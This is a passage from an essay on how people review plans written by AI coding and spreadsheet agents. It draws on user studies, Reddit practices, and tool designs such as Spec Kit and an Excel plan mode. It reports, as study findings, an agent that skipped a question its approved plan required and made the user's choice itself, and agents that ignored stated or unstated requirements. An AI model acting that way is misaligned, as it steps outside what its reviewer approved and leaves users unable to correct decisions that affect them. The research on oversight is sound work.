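Saved plans are usually ones that somebody was content to keep, because a plan that a developer rejects and deletes never reaches GitHub. The collection therefore can't show why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. If developers often send plans back because the plans obscure a drawback, the saved plans would be the corrected versions and would look better than the plans reviewers normally see.

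Of the 85 plans, 78 appear in only one commit (a saved set of changes), so the project's history has no earlier drafts to show how they developed. It also doesn't show whether an agent or a person wrote the plan, whether anyone edited it, or whether the agent ever used it. For 27 plans, the developer credited Claude or Cursor as a co-author of the commit.

Most plans probably stay on developers' own machines. Cursor introduced its plan mode only in October 2025, and Claude Code's plan folder is easy to overlook. A developer who moves a plan into a public project may have written it for colleagues and explained more than usual, or may have saved it by accident along with everything else. Abubakar and colleagues lean towards accident for most of the files, since few were ever revised or mentioned elsewhere in the project.

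### A template with a section for risks

A company can avoid relying on developers' habits by giving the agent a fixed template. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes one in OpenDev, an open-source agent that runs on the command line. For larger tasks, OpenDev's main agent starts a planner, a second agent that explores the code, evaluates risks, considers tradeoffs and then writes a plan with seven sections:

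1. Goal
2. Context
3. Files to modify
4. New files to create
5. Implementation steps
6. Verification criteria
7. Risks

The template covers the three kinds of section most common on GitHub and adds one for risks, but it has none for alternatives. The planner is supposed to consider tradeoffs during its analysis but has no set place to report them, so its plans could be much like those from Claude Code, where the prompt told the model to leave alternatives out.

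A section on risks is useful, but it covers only what might go wrong. For the shop, the planner would probably warn that the copy could fail or that some records could be lost. The four-hour closure will happen even if everything goes right, so the planner could fill in the section conscientiously without mentioning it. A section called "What this approach gives up" would prompt the planner to include the closure.

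OpenDev's main agent is also instructed never to estimate how long a task will take. The rule is understandable because estimates are easy to get wrong, but the shop owner can't compare the two plans without knowing how long the site would be closed. The planner has its own prompt, so the rule may not apply to its plans. If it does, the plan could include the closure but not its length.

A planner can also raise the choice by asking the user a question. OpenDev has a tool for asking multiple-choice questions, and its planner can use it. The examples in the main agent's prompt are "Should I use Redis or Memcached?" (two systems for keeping frequently used data in fast storage) and "Which library should we use for X?" In both cases the user has already asked about the choice, but the shop owner who asks for a database move hasn't asked about maintenance mode. When the plan is ready, the user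 can approve it or send it back for revision.

### When a plan runs to 2,000 lines

Other tools call for far more detail. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent write a specification before any code, and the agent builds from it. Amazon's Kiro produces separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution" of principles for the whole project, then produces a specification, a plan and a task list for each feature. These documents have plenty of room to describe alternatives and give reasons.

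These plans can be a chore to read. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer with over 20 years of experience, describes trying both tools. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" (short statements of what someone needs from the software) with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her many files that repeated one another and the existing code. She found these files tedious and would rather have reviewed code.

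Böckeler never finished building her feature with Spec Kit. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run the tool and review its documents, and would have felt much more in control. The documents didn't guarantee control. Once, Spec Kit's research step correctly described classes (units of code) that already existed, but the agent treated the descriptions as new requirements and created the classes again.

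In *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer at the software consultancy Scott Logic removed a feature for managing race circuits from a personal go-karting app and had an agent rebuild it with Spec Kit. The agent wrote 2,577 lines of documents and 689 lines of code. The developer spent about three and a half hours on review, including two hours on the plan and its supporting files, which totaled 2,067 lines. The app then did not work because of a simple bug, which the developer fixed by pasting the error message into the chat.

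Using the developer's normal method of short prompts and small steps, the agent wrote about 1,000 lines in eight minutes, and review and testing took another 24. The comparison puts Spec Kit at a disadvantage because the developer had built the feature before and had few open questions for a plan to settle. The developer was also unsure whether Spec Kit's users were supposed to review the plan, and noted that the two hours might have been unnecessary.

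The extra length doesn't seem to have made this developer skim. The developer went through the 230 lines of the specification stage and made some changes in 15 minutes, or about 15 lines a minute. The plan took two hours, or about 17 lines a minute. If other reviewers read at a similarly steady pace, a plan ten times as long will take them roughly ten times as long to read, and many will stop before the end.

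Spec Kit's plan gave reasons for its decisions in a 406-line research file. The file explained, for example, why the agent would use a set of interface components that every other page of the app already used. The much shorter specification listed a more valuable assumption, that the app would have to convert existing records to the new format. The developer called this insightful, and someone about to approve a change would want to know that it affects old data.

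Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026) reports a better experience. It says the tool works for adding features to existing software, and describes a constitution as worthwhile for any project. It also describes a lighter routine, in which an agent helps draft a description of the task and checks it for completeness and against the constitution. A second command hands the description to the agent, which asks clarifying questions before it builds anything. This routine keeps the check against the project's principles and gives the developer less to read.

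### Short plans omit the choice and long plans bury it

A six-step plan leaves out the alternative. An agent can explain both options in full in a 2,000-line plan, but the owner may never read that explanation. Limits on length, such as the seven-step maximum in the Excel plan mode that Kumar and colleagues built, save the reader time but leave less room for alternatives.

The order of the material can ease the problem. Suppose a plan explains 40 decisions, each takes 30 seconds to read, and two of them matter to the user. The whole plan takes 20 minutes. A reader who stops after five minutes has read ten decisions. If the two important ones could be anywhere, the chance that the reader has seen both is

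10/40 × 9/39 ≈ 0.06,

or 6%, and the chance of having seen neither is 30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56, or 56%. If the agent puts the two important decisions first, the reader finishes both within a minute. The plan is exactly as long as before.

The agent then has to identify which decisions are important. It seems useful to consider whether a reasonable user might choose differently and how much harm a wrong choice would do. Almost nobody would object to the go-karting app using the same components on every page, so that explanation can go at the end or be left out. But some owners would refuse to close the shop for four hours, and the wrong plan could cost them thousands of dollars. The agent has no figure for the value of an hour, but it can recognise that customers will notice the closure.

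This selection can fail, and then the summary at the top could do harm, because an owner who reads "Decisions for you: none" will have less reason to study the steps. For a high-stakes task, it would be safer to keep the long version available and have someone with the right expertise read it.

### How developers test a plan before approving it

Many developers question a plan before they accept it, often with the help of the agent that wrote it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, a two-stage study of how developers supervise coding agents, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) first observed 19 developers with at least three years of experience. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own work, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent.

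The researchers then collected 41,757 posts from three Reddit forums for programmers, written between May 17 and August 17, 2026. They used a language model to find discussions about supervising agents and mark relevant passages. They analysed the 102 threads with the most marked passages by hand. These threads contained 12,912 comments.

This method favours people who enjoy discussing their routines at length, and two of the three forums are for users of Claude Code and Codex. Park and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the practices improve the software, so the study is best read as a description of what committed users do.

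These users plan in several rounds. One of the observed developers kept revising the plan with an AI until it was right before assigning the work. On Reddit, developers said they put effort into the plan so they could leave the agent alone afterwards, in one case for days. A tradeoff they miss during planning could go unnoticed for just as long.

#### Asking the agent to find gaps

Some developers write a plan themselves and ask the agent to look for flaws in it. One of them used AI for "stress testing it and looking to see if I missed anything" before drafting the final version. Others have the agent interview them. A developer on Reddit would describe a feature, type "/grill-me", and answer questions until the agent fully understood the feature.

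The interview is more likely than a stress test to bring out a global tradeoff. A stress test usually checks whether the plan will work. An agent looking for faults in Plan B might ask whether the backup is complete or whether the new tables match the old ones, and Plan B could pass every check. In an interview, the agent asks what the user wants, and "Can the site be offline during the move?" is a natural question to ask someone moving a live database. The agent still has to think of it, but the developer can help by asking for questions about cost, downtime and safety as well as missing details.

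#### Comparing plans from different agents

Developers also use disagreements between agents. One developer gave two models similar prompts, had each write a plan and asked them to borrow each other's good ideas. The model that did better then merged the plans, and the other checked the result. Another developer had Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it, and the two went back and forth until they agreed.

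Two independent plans are the most direct way to reveal an option that one plan would leave out. If one model proposes closing the shop and the other proposes keeping it open, the owner can see the choice without having suspected it. How often this happens depends on how often the models favour different approaches. Suppose each model independently proposes Plan A 20% of the time and Plan B otherwise. Two plans will then differ with probability

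2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

With five plans, the chance of seeing both approaches rises to 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.67. These figures are invented, and they are probably optimistic because models are unlikely to choose independently. Abubakar and colleagues cite research in which coding tools favoured popular technologies even when they suited the task badly. If every model favours maintenance mode as the standard method, all five plans may close the shop.

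The user also needs to see the disagreement. When the agents merge their plans or argue until they agree, the final document may contain only the winning approach. The owner would then be reviewing Plan B alone again, but with more confidence in it because two models agreed on it. It would be better to read both drafts, or to ask for a list of their differences and the drawbacks of each option.

A second model is more useful for finding tradeoffs as a planner than as a critic. Codex can check Claude's plan for errors, find none, and approve it without considering its tradeoffs. The developer could instead ask Codex for the best plan that makes the opposite choice on cost, speed or safety.

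#### Stating what the agent must not do

Developers on Reddit recommended listing non-goals along with goals. One gave the examples "do not start x", "do not rewrite y" and "preserve z". Another wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could modify, the behaviour they expected and what the agent must not touch. One of the observed developers similarly wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for.

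A non-goal settles a tradeoff that the developer has already noticed. If the shop owner writes "do not take the site offline", the agent has to propose something like Plan A. An owner who never considered downtime won't write that sentence. A rule about which files to edit would allow either plan.

Constraints can still help reveal the tradeoff behind a preference. An owner might ask for one plan that keeps the site open and another that costs as little as possible. Comparing the two would show how much more it costs to stay open. The owner only needs to suspect that money and availability conflict, which is much easier than suspecting a particular fault in a plan.

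#### Keeping the plan in view

Other practices help the agent stick to the plan. Developers divide the work into small pieces and decide in advance what counts as finishing each one, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside one file has changed. Some refer the agent back to the plan at every step, or use a tool that repeats the goal at the end of each prompt so that the model keeps working toward it.

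These measures address the fourth condition, that the agent keeps to what the reviewer approved. They don't help the reviewer discover the plan's tradeoffs. If the shop owner has approved Plan B without thinking about lost orders, the reminders will keep the agent following the plan to close the site.

Even developers who plan carefully expect to find some of the choices later. One of the 19 developers told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture all of his or her intent, and that the agent fills some gaps by guessing. The developer saw those guesses only when reviewing the finished work. A new dashboard can often still be changed at that stage, but for the shop it would be too late.

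## An experiment with 248 people: who noticed a flawed plan

Developers can describe how they question plans but can't count the flaws they missed, so researchers have to measure that by showing people plans with known flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an AI agent, whose initial plans for three of the tasks were flawed.

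The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already well behind the best ones when the paper appeared. It worked in a simulation, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights.

### Who could change the plan

The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out, turning each main step into a single action such as a bank transfer. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan or had to take it as it was, and whether they could check and correct each action or only received the result. This 2 × 2 design gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

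Participants who could edit the plan could reword, add or delete a step, or split one step into two. They could also open a list of the actions available to the agent. Those who took part in execution saw each action before it ran. They could let it proceed, comment and have the agent try again, or specify a different action.

The 127 people with fixed plans reported whether they trusted each plan, but they couldn't reject it, and their answers didn't affect what the agent did. They therefore had less reason to read closely than someone approving a real plan. The 121 people who could edit the plans were in a more realistic position. All participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result, which is a small reward for extra care.

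### The six tasks and the three flaws

In a small pilot study, people rated how risky it would be to rely on the agent for various tasks. The researchers chose three tasks with high ratings (exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair) and three with low ratings (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). All three flawed plans were for high-risk tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate people's reactions to a flaw from their reactions to a risky task.

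In the currency task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan puts both transactions under one main step. The agent performs only one action per main step, so it buys the euros but never sells the dollars. A participant could fix this by splitting the step.

In the credit card task, the user gives only the last five digits of the card number, and the plan has no step for looking up the rest. The repair plan ends with an unnecessary step in which the agent sends the user the reservation number. The step looks right because the user had asked for that number, but the agent has no action for sending it. In the researchers' example, the agent requests the repair a second time instead.

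These flaws are hard to see without knowing how this agent turns steps into actions. The researchers explained the format in a tutorial, but a participant who had forgotten it would see a tidy plan that seemed to cover the whole request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

### Participants distrusted sound and flawed plans equally often

For each task, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered every requirement and included all the necessary details. They counted trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. He and colleagues write in their abstract that users can easily "mistrust" agents with plausible plans, by which they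 mean that users trust plans they should doubt.

The table covers the participants who couldn't edit the plan. In each cell, the first figure is for those whose agent worked alone, and the second is for those who took part in execution.

| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 21%, 11% | 78%, 72% |
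| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10%, 3% | 44%, 42% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 6%, 3% | 95%, 89% |
| Book flights | Sound | 13%, 16% | 98%, 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19%, 19% | 6%, 23% |

Only 3% to 21% of participants distrusted the flawed plans. The six figures for the flawed plans average 12.7%, and so do the six for the sound plans, so as a group the participants didn't distinguish between the two. Their calibrated trust averaged about 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them. Claude Code's 39% rejection rate doesn't show whether its users do better, because it counts rejections of good and bad plans together.

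Across all four groups, participants tended to trust a plan less when the task seemed riskier, but their trust had little to do with the plan's quality. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, trust had a correlation of −0.29 with perceived risk and 0.06 with quality. Participants who had more experience with language models trusted the agent more, but they were no better at telling which plans deserved trust.

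### Some of the misplaced trust was reasonable

The researchers asked participants about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan, which often didn't match the outcome. The agent completed the credit card task correctly in 78% and 72% of cases despite the flaw in the plan, so participants who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. (These success rates seem to conflict with the paper's appendix, where the researchers write that the agent can't complete the task correctly without the full card number.) Participants who trusted the plan for the trip to Japan counted as calibrated, although the agent usually got the trip wrong.

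The currency task is the clearest test because its plan was flawed and the agent failed every time. Of the 127 people with fixed plans, about 20 (16%) distrusted this one. That is a poor result, but it comes from a single plan with a rather technical flaw.

### Editing repaired a few plans and damaged others

He and colleagues expected editing to work like debugging and make people more critical. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times.

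The next table shows these participants' results. In cells with two figures, the first is again for participants whose agent carried out the plan alone.

| Task | Quality before editing | Quality after editing | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 10%, 13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 66%, 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 36%, 52% |
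| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 75%, 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 92%, 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 3%, 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 47%, 56% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency task. About 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of the 127 who couldn't. The rest of the editors could have split the step and had a small financial incentive to do so, but still got a wrong result.

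The plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip already had the highest grade, so editing could not raise their grades. This partly explains the lower average, but the repair plan also got worse, although deleting one step would have fixed it. Some participants found the plans too detailed, and they may have deleted details that the agent needed. Editing did the most harm in the alarm task, where the agent set the alarms correctly in 95% and 89% of cases without editing, compared with 75% and 82% after editing.

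Overall, the agent's results were correct 54% of the time when participants couldn't intervene, 53% when they took part only in execution, 47% when they only edited the plan, and 56% when they did both. These differences weren't consistent enough across tasks for the researchers to conclude that either form of involvement generally improves results. People who did both may have caught some of the problems they had introduced while editing.

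People who took part in both stages also reported a heavier load on a standard workload questionnaire, and involvement in planning affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who edited plans were less confident in them but no better at judging which ones to trust, so a reviewer's hesitation may not mean that the review is working.

The participants had to fix the plan's text themselves, in an unfamiliar format. Claude Code's users can instead send a plan back with a comment, which should avoid some of this damage.

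### A choice the plan put off

The request for the trip to Japan lists seven sights, schedules the deer park in Nara for October 4, and limits hotels to 10,000 yen a night. The agent plans to draw up itineraries, ask the user to select one, and book the hotels. The researchers gave this plan the top grade, and 81% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

When the agent worked alone, it usually selected "route-1" without asking anyone and booked hotels to match. That route conflicted with the request, and the correct choice was "route-2". In the two groups without a say in execution, about 6 of 124 people (5%) ended up with a correct trip, compared with about 28 of 124 (23%) in the two groups that took part in execution. This was the only task where taking part in execution brought a statistically significant improvement.

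Reviewing the plan more carefully couldn't have prevented the mistake, because the plan only gave a procedure for making the choice. The participants couldn't judge the choice itself until the agent had drawn up the itineraries. Those who edited the plan did no better than those with fixed plans.

Most users would probably expect the agent to ask them a question at that point. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate ordinary websites, wanted the agent to ask which option they preferred when it found several reasonable ones. In the trip task, the approved plan included such a question. The agent skipped it whenever it worked alone, so the fourth condition for effective approval was not met either.

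More than three-quarters of the people who took part in executing the plan still ended up with the wrong trip, even though they had a chance to intervene. The proposed action named only "route-1", so participants had to compare the itinerary with the request to see why it was wrong, which was much harder than clicking "Proceed".

The same thing could happen with the shop's database. Suppose the agent's plan includes the step "compare ways of copying the records and use the most suitable one". That step lets the agent decide whether to close the shop for four hours, but it sounds more careful than Plan B, and the owner would probably approve it. A later prompt such as "Proceed with method 1?" would hardly help unless it also showed the four hours and the $700. The owner could instead give the agent a rule in advance, such as "keep the site open unless it costs more than $1,000", but the agent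 might not follow it. In the trip task, the agent ignored requirements that the user had already stated.

### Would a newer model change the result?

GPT-3.5-turbo made many mistakes that current models would probably avoid. Even with a top-graded plan, about a third of its results were wrong, mostly because it filled in an action incorrectly or failed to produce a valid one. A better agent would also be unlikely to skip half of a currency order because both halves were under the same heading. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how today's products perform.

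People's ability to notice flaws may not have changed as much. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model, but several studies from 2026 tested similar skills.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from an agent running on GPT-5. The employees saw each answer along with the agent's plan, actions and screenshots of its work. For half of the tasks, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the list and 13 of 24 without it. The list reduced the average time to catch an error from 271 to 230 seconds. When they accepted a wrong answer, the list also appeared to raise their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

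Catching 13 of 24, or 54%, is far better than the 16% in the currency task, but these participants knew they were looking for wrong answers, could search the web, and had a finished result to check. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The same impression may also explain the misplaced trust in the 248-person experiment, according to He and colleagues, since all of its plans had a clear, logical structure.

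Whether reviewers notice a flaw also depends on its type. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, had 20 professionals correct a flawed plan and review a flawed data analysis without AI help. Across the two exercises, more than half of the participants raised most of the defects that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving out people who hadn't adopted the software under study. But almost nobody caught defects that required checking a claim against the evidence. All 20 missed the problem with a passage about what a negative correlation would mean, even though the reported correlations were close to zero.

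The flaws in the experiment by He and colleagues are mostly of this harder type. The repair plan reads well, and a reviewer can see that its last step is wrong only by comparing it with the list of available actions. This may explain much of the low detection rate, and it suggests that reviewers would do better with plans whose flaws are obvious from the text.

More effort doesn't guarantee that people make the right check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing an agent's work ran tests and inspected its output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

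Prolific workers handling an invented bank account may take less care than people managing their own money. But the experiment also showed everyone the plan and asked about it, which ordinary products don't do. Ghosh and colleagues, who tested ways to make reviewers more critical, interviewed 12 people who had received a plan along with a finished draft. Only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft.

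### Noticing an error and noticing a tradeoff

The flaws in the experiment were objective errors. For example, the user asked for two currency transactions and the agent would make only one, so careful reviewers who understood the agent would agree that the plan was wrong. Plan B for the shop, by contrast, fulfils the request, because the customer records end up in the new database. Careful reviewers could still disagree about it because downtime would be worse for one of them than for another.

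A reviewer can find an error by comparing the plan with the request, the facts or the agent's abilities. Finding a tradeoff requires comparing the plan with another plan, which the agent may not have shown.

Users do have an advantage with tradeoffs, because they know their own priorities. Nobody in the experiment had a personal reason to care whether the agent sold the $5,000, but a shop owner who lost a day's orders last winter may immediately notice the words "maintenance mode" in a plan, even without knowing how the agent turns steps into actions. People with such strong and specific concerns could find a tradeoff easier to notice than the flaw in the currency plan.

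This advantage helps only if something prompts the user to apply those priorities. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use an agent to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The participants presumably all knew where they lived, but most didn't realise that it affected the answer.

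Ticket prices at the aquarium also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted a solution based on the average price, another on the highest, and the third on weekend prices. These choices are simpler than a global tradeoff, but they also depend on the user, so no reviewer could have marked one solution as correct.

Priorities can also change once people see what is available. Several participants in the same study changed their goals partway through, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. The shop owner may likewise have no firm view on downtime until the agent explains that avoiding it costs $700.

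Users are also less likely to learn from a tradeoff the agent settled badly than from a step it forgot. If the agent forgets to sell the dollars, the user can see them in the account the next day. If it closes the shop for four hours, it will report a successful move, and the owner may never find out that the site could have stayed open.

We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate what share of reviewers would notice a tradeoff. Its grading scale also doesn't account for tradeoffs. Plan A and Plan B could both earn a 5 by covering every requirement in enough detail, and a participant who distrusted Plan B because of the closure would count as miscalibrated.

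Researchers could test this better by showing everyone Plan B by itself and deducting money for each hour the shop is closed, with a small deduction for half of the group and a large one for the rest. If people noticed the tradeoff, those facing the large deduction would object much more often. If both halves objected equally often, their objections would be no more informative about the tradeoff than the 12.7% distrust rates were about the flaws.

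## Excel's plan mode: clarifying questions compared with the finished plan

A reviewer who sees only Plan B has to think of Plan A without help. The agent can save the reviewer this work by asking about downtime before it writes the plan. In a study published in July 2026, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft built a plan mode for Excel that begins with clarifying questions. They recorded when users said what they wanted, so the study shows how much users said in answer to questions and how much after reading the plan.

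### How the prototype works

The researchers started with an internal version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that could already edit workbooks by itself. In plan mode, the agent first reads the workbook and the conversation. If the request is ambiguous or allows several valid approaches, it asks questions, which the user answers in the chat. It then writes a plan of at most seven steps, each one sentence long and without low-level technical detail.

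The agent may not ask the same question twice. If the reviewer skips a question, the agent states its assumption in the plan, so the reviewer can still object without having to answer every question.

The plan stays visible in its own pane, where the user can add, delete, reorder or reword steps. The user can run the whole plan or only the steps up to a chosen point. In early trials, a single agent with instructions for both planning and editing sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning, so the researchers built a separate planning agent with no editing tools.

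### Twenty-four people, two tasks each

The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew how to write formulas, but almost none had worked with an agent that edits spreadsheets. Each did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "Act Mode", in which the same agent starts editing immediately. Some created a personal budget and a personal schedule. The others used large datasets to choose a film and plan a vacation. All participants had about 15 minutes per task and thought aloud while a researcher watched.

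The researchers counted each participant's requirements, such as an expense category, a chart or a rule for filtering films, and noted what had prompted each one. They also recorded what the finished workbooks contained and asked participants to compare the two modes in a questionnaire.

| Average per participant | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the user volunteered | 3.1 | 4.3 |
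| Requirements in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements after reading the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements after seeing the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Text the model generated (tokens, approximate) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

These requirements include follow-ups and repetitions. Participants stated almost the same number of new requirements in both modes, 6.5 in plan mode and 6.4 in act mode. The clarifying questions therefore mostly affected the point at which people stated their requirements, and drew out more detail. Of the 49 follow-ups in plan mode, 40 were answers to a question.

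Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. Reading the plan prompted about a sixth as many requirements as the questions did. This comparison favors the questions, because they came first and the plan already included the answers, leaving less for the reader to add. A fairer test would give some users a plan without asking them questions first. Still, the result is consistent with people finding it easier to answer a question about a choice than to find the choice in a list of steps.

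### Few people edited the plan

Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, either through the chat or in the pane. Only two edited it in the pane, although 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues don't report what the ten changed or how many plans participants rejected outright. They illustrate editing with an invented user, Khushi, who makes two local choices, removing debt payments from the expense categories in her household budget and asking for a chart.

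The other 14 participants may have left the plan alone because the questions had already covered what they wanted, or they may have gone along with a plan that looked reasonable. Kumar and colleagues say the agent's view of what mattered may have strongly influenced the results, because participants answered most questions and usually didn't revise the plan. They suggest designing questions that make users think harder about their requests. Quizzes about a plan's assumptions, which the next section covers, are one way to do this.

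The researchers also argue that the editing features were valuable even when nobody used them, because they gave participants a sense of control. That feeling is a benefit for someone making a schedule, but it could be a drawback for someone approving a costly plan if it replaces a careful check.

### Similar workbooks, but a preference for planning

The finished workbooks differed little in content. The typical budget had 9 features, such as a comparison of expected and actual expenses, in plan mode and 10.5 in Act Mode. Budgets made in Act Mode had more than twice as many tables but held much the same kinds of information. In the film and vacation tasks, participants used a median of 4.5 columns of data in plan mode and 5 in Act Mode.

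Participants were also about equally happy with both results. Twenty-two were very satisfied with the one from plan mode and 23 with the other. Yet they preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. Kumar and colleagues conclude that plan mode's benefits come mainly from the interaction, including the clarifying questions and the interface.

The preference was much stronger for budgets and schedules than for films and vacations. The nine participants who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more, presumably because they needed the questions less.

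The similar workbooks don't show that the two modes handled tradeoffs equally well. The researchers recorded what kinds of information each workbook contained, not how well it suited the person's goals. A budget that puts spare money into savings and one that uses it to pay off a credit card could look identical by this measure, because both can have sections on income, expenses and savings.

### Savings first or debt first?

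Suppose a household asks an agent for "a budget that gets our finances in order". The household owes $3,000 on a credit card at 2% interest a month, has no savings, and has $500 left each month after paying its regular bills and the card's interest. It could save $3,000 first and then repay the card, or repay the card first and then save. The calculations leave out interest earned on the savings and the small amounts freed up as the card's interest falls.

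| | Savings first | Debt first |
|---|---|---|
| Savings after six months | $3,000 | $0 |
| Debt after six months | $3,000 | $0 |
| Interest in months 1 to 6 | $360 | $210 |
| Interest in months 7 to 12 | $210 | $0 |
| Total interest | $570 | $210 |

Either way, the household has $3,000 in savings and no debt after a year. Saving first costs $360 more, but it leaves the household with cash for an emergency. If the boiler breaks after four months, the household has $2,000 in the bank. If it had paid off the debt first, it would have no savings, but could put the repair on the card, provided the lender still allowed it. The card would be less help after a job loss, because a landlord may not accept it for rent. The better choice therefore depends partly on how secure the household's income is, which the agent can't look up.

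A finished plan might settle this with the step "Add a savings sheet that puts the monthly surplus into an emergency fund until it reaches $3,000". An emergency fund is sensible, and another step could list the card's interest among the monthly bills. But a reader couldn't learn from either step that repaying the card has to wait, or that waiting costs $360.

The agent could instead ask, "Should your spare $500 go into savings first, or towards the credit card?" The household would then know that it has a choice. If the agent skipped the question, Kumar and colleagues' prototype would show the assumption in the plan, for example "savings come before debt", which is still clearer than showing the step alone.

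But the question doesn't mention the cost, and many people would answer "savings" out of habit. A better question would add that saving first costs about $360 more in interest but leaves cash for emergencies, which would help the household judge the tradeoff as well as notice it.

### The agent chooses what to ask

The agent could also ask about the time period, the sources of income and the charts but never mention the order of savings and debt. After answering five questions, a household may reasonably assume that the agent has asked about everything important.

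Anthropic says the difficulty is distinguishing gaps an agent can fill by looking things up from gaps about preferences that only the user can settle. The company trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, although auto mode discourages clarifying questions.

Recent tests suggest that agents often miss gaps of the second kind. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents questions with some of the information removed. When the missing information was the user's preferences, such as the criteria for comparing products, the agents asked about it in at most 2.1% of runs on any of the three question sets. They sometimes stated an assumption instead, but mostly they showed no sign of noticing the gap. Removing preferences harmed the answers less than removing the question's scope, so the agents' guesses about preferences may often have been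 acceptable.

Stating an assumption didn't prevent a loss of quality. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed no gap. This may be because the gaps the agents noticed were the hardest to fill. The agents also went straight on to write the report, whereas a user reviewing a plan can see the assumption while it is still easy to correct.

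Missing restrictions seem to prompt few questions because an agent can finish the task without them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and context) on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with something vague or missing. Agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks when the goal was missing. They completed 77.5% when the restrictions were missing, about the same as with full instructions, but followed those unstated restrictions in only 4.7% of runs.

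The agents couldn't have known those restrictions without asking, and Huang and colleagues found that they rarely asked. The budget agent can similarly produce a complete, tidy workbook without knowing whether debt should come first. But the test had no planning stage, and the prototype's explicit instruction to ask questions should help. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete versions, they asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

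*Asking What Matters* (2026) tested clarifying questions for software tasks with a simulated user and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The Excel prototype asked about four questions per participant. One of them could easily be about savings and debt, but only if the agent prioritises that topic over formatting details such as chart colours.

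### People discover what they want while working

Even a good clarifying question may come before the user can answer it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who program for their own purposes, not professionally, tend to discover their requirements as they work. Someone who has never seen their spending in a table may have no opinion yet on how to rank savings and debt. One participant preferred Act Mode because "you can just change your mind on the fly."

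People also often leave out information they have because it seems obvious to them, even when their request allows several reasonable interpretations (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). A household with unstable income may take its need for cash in the bank for granted and never tell the agent.

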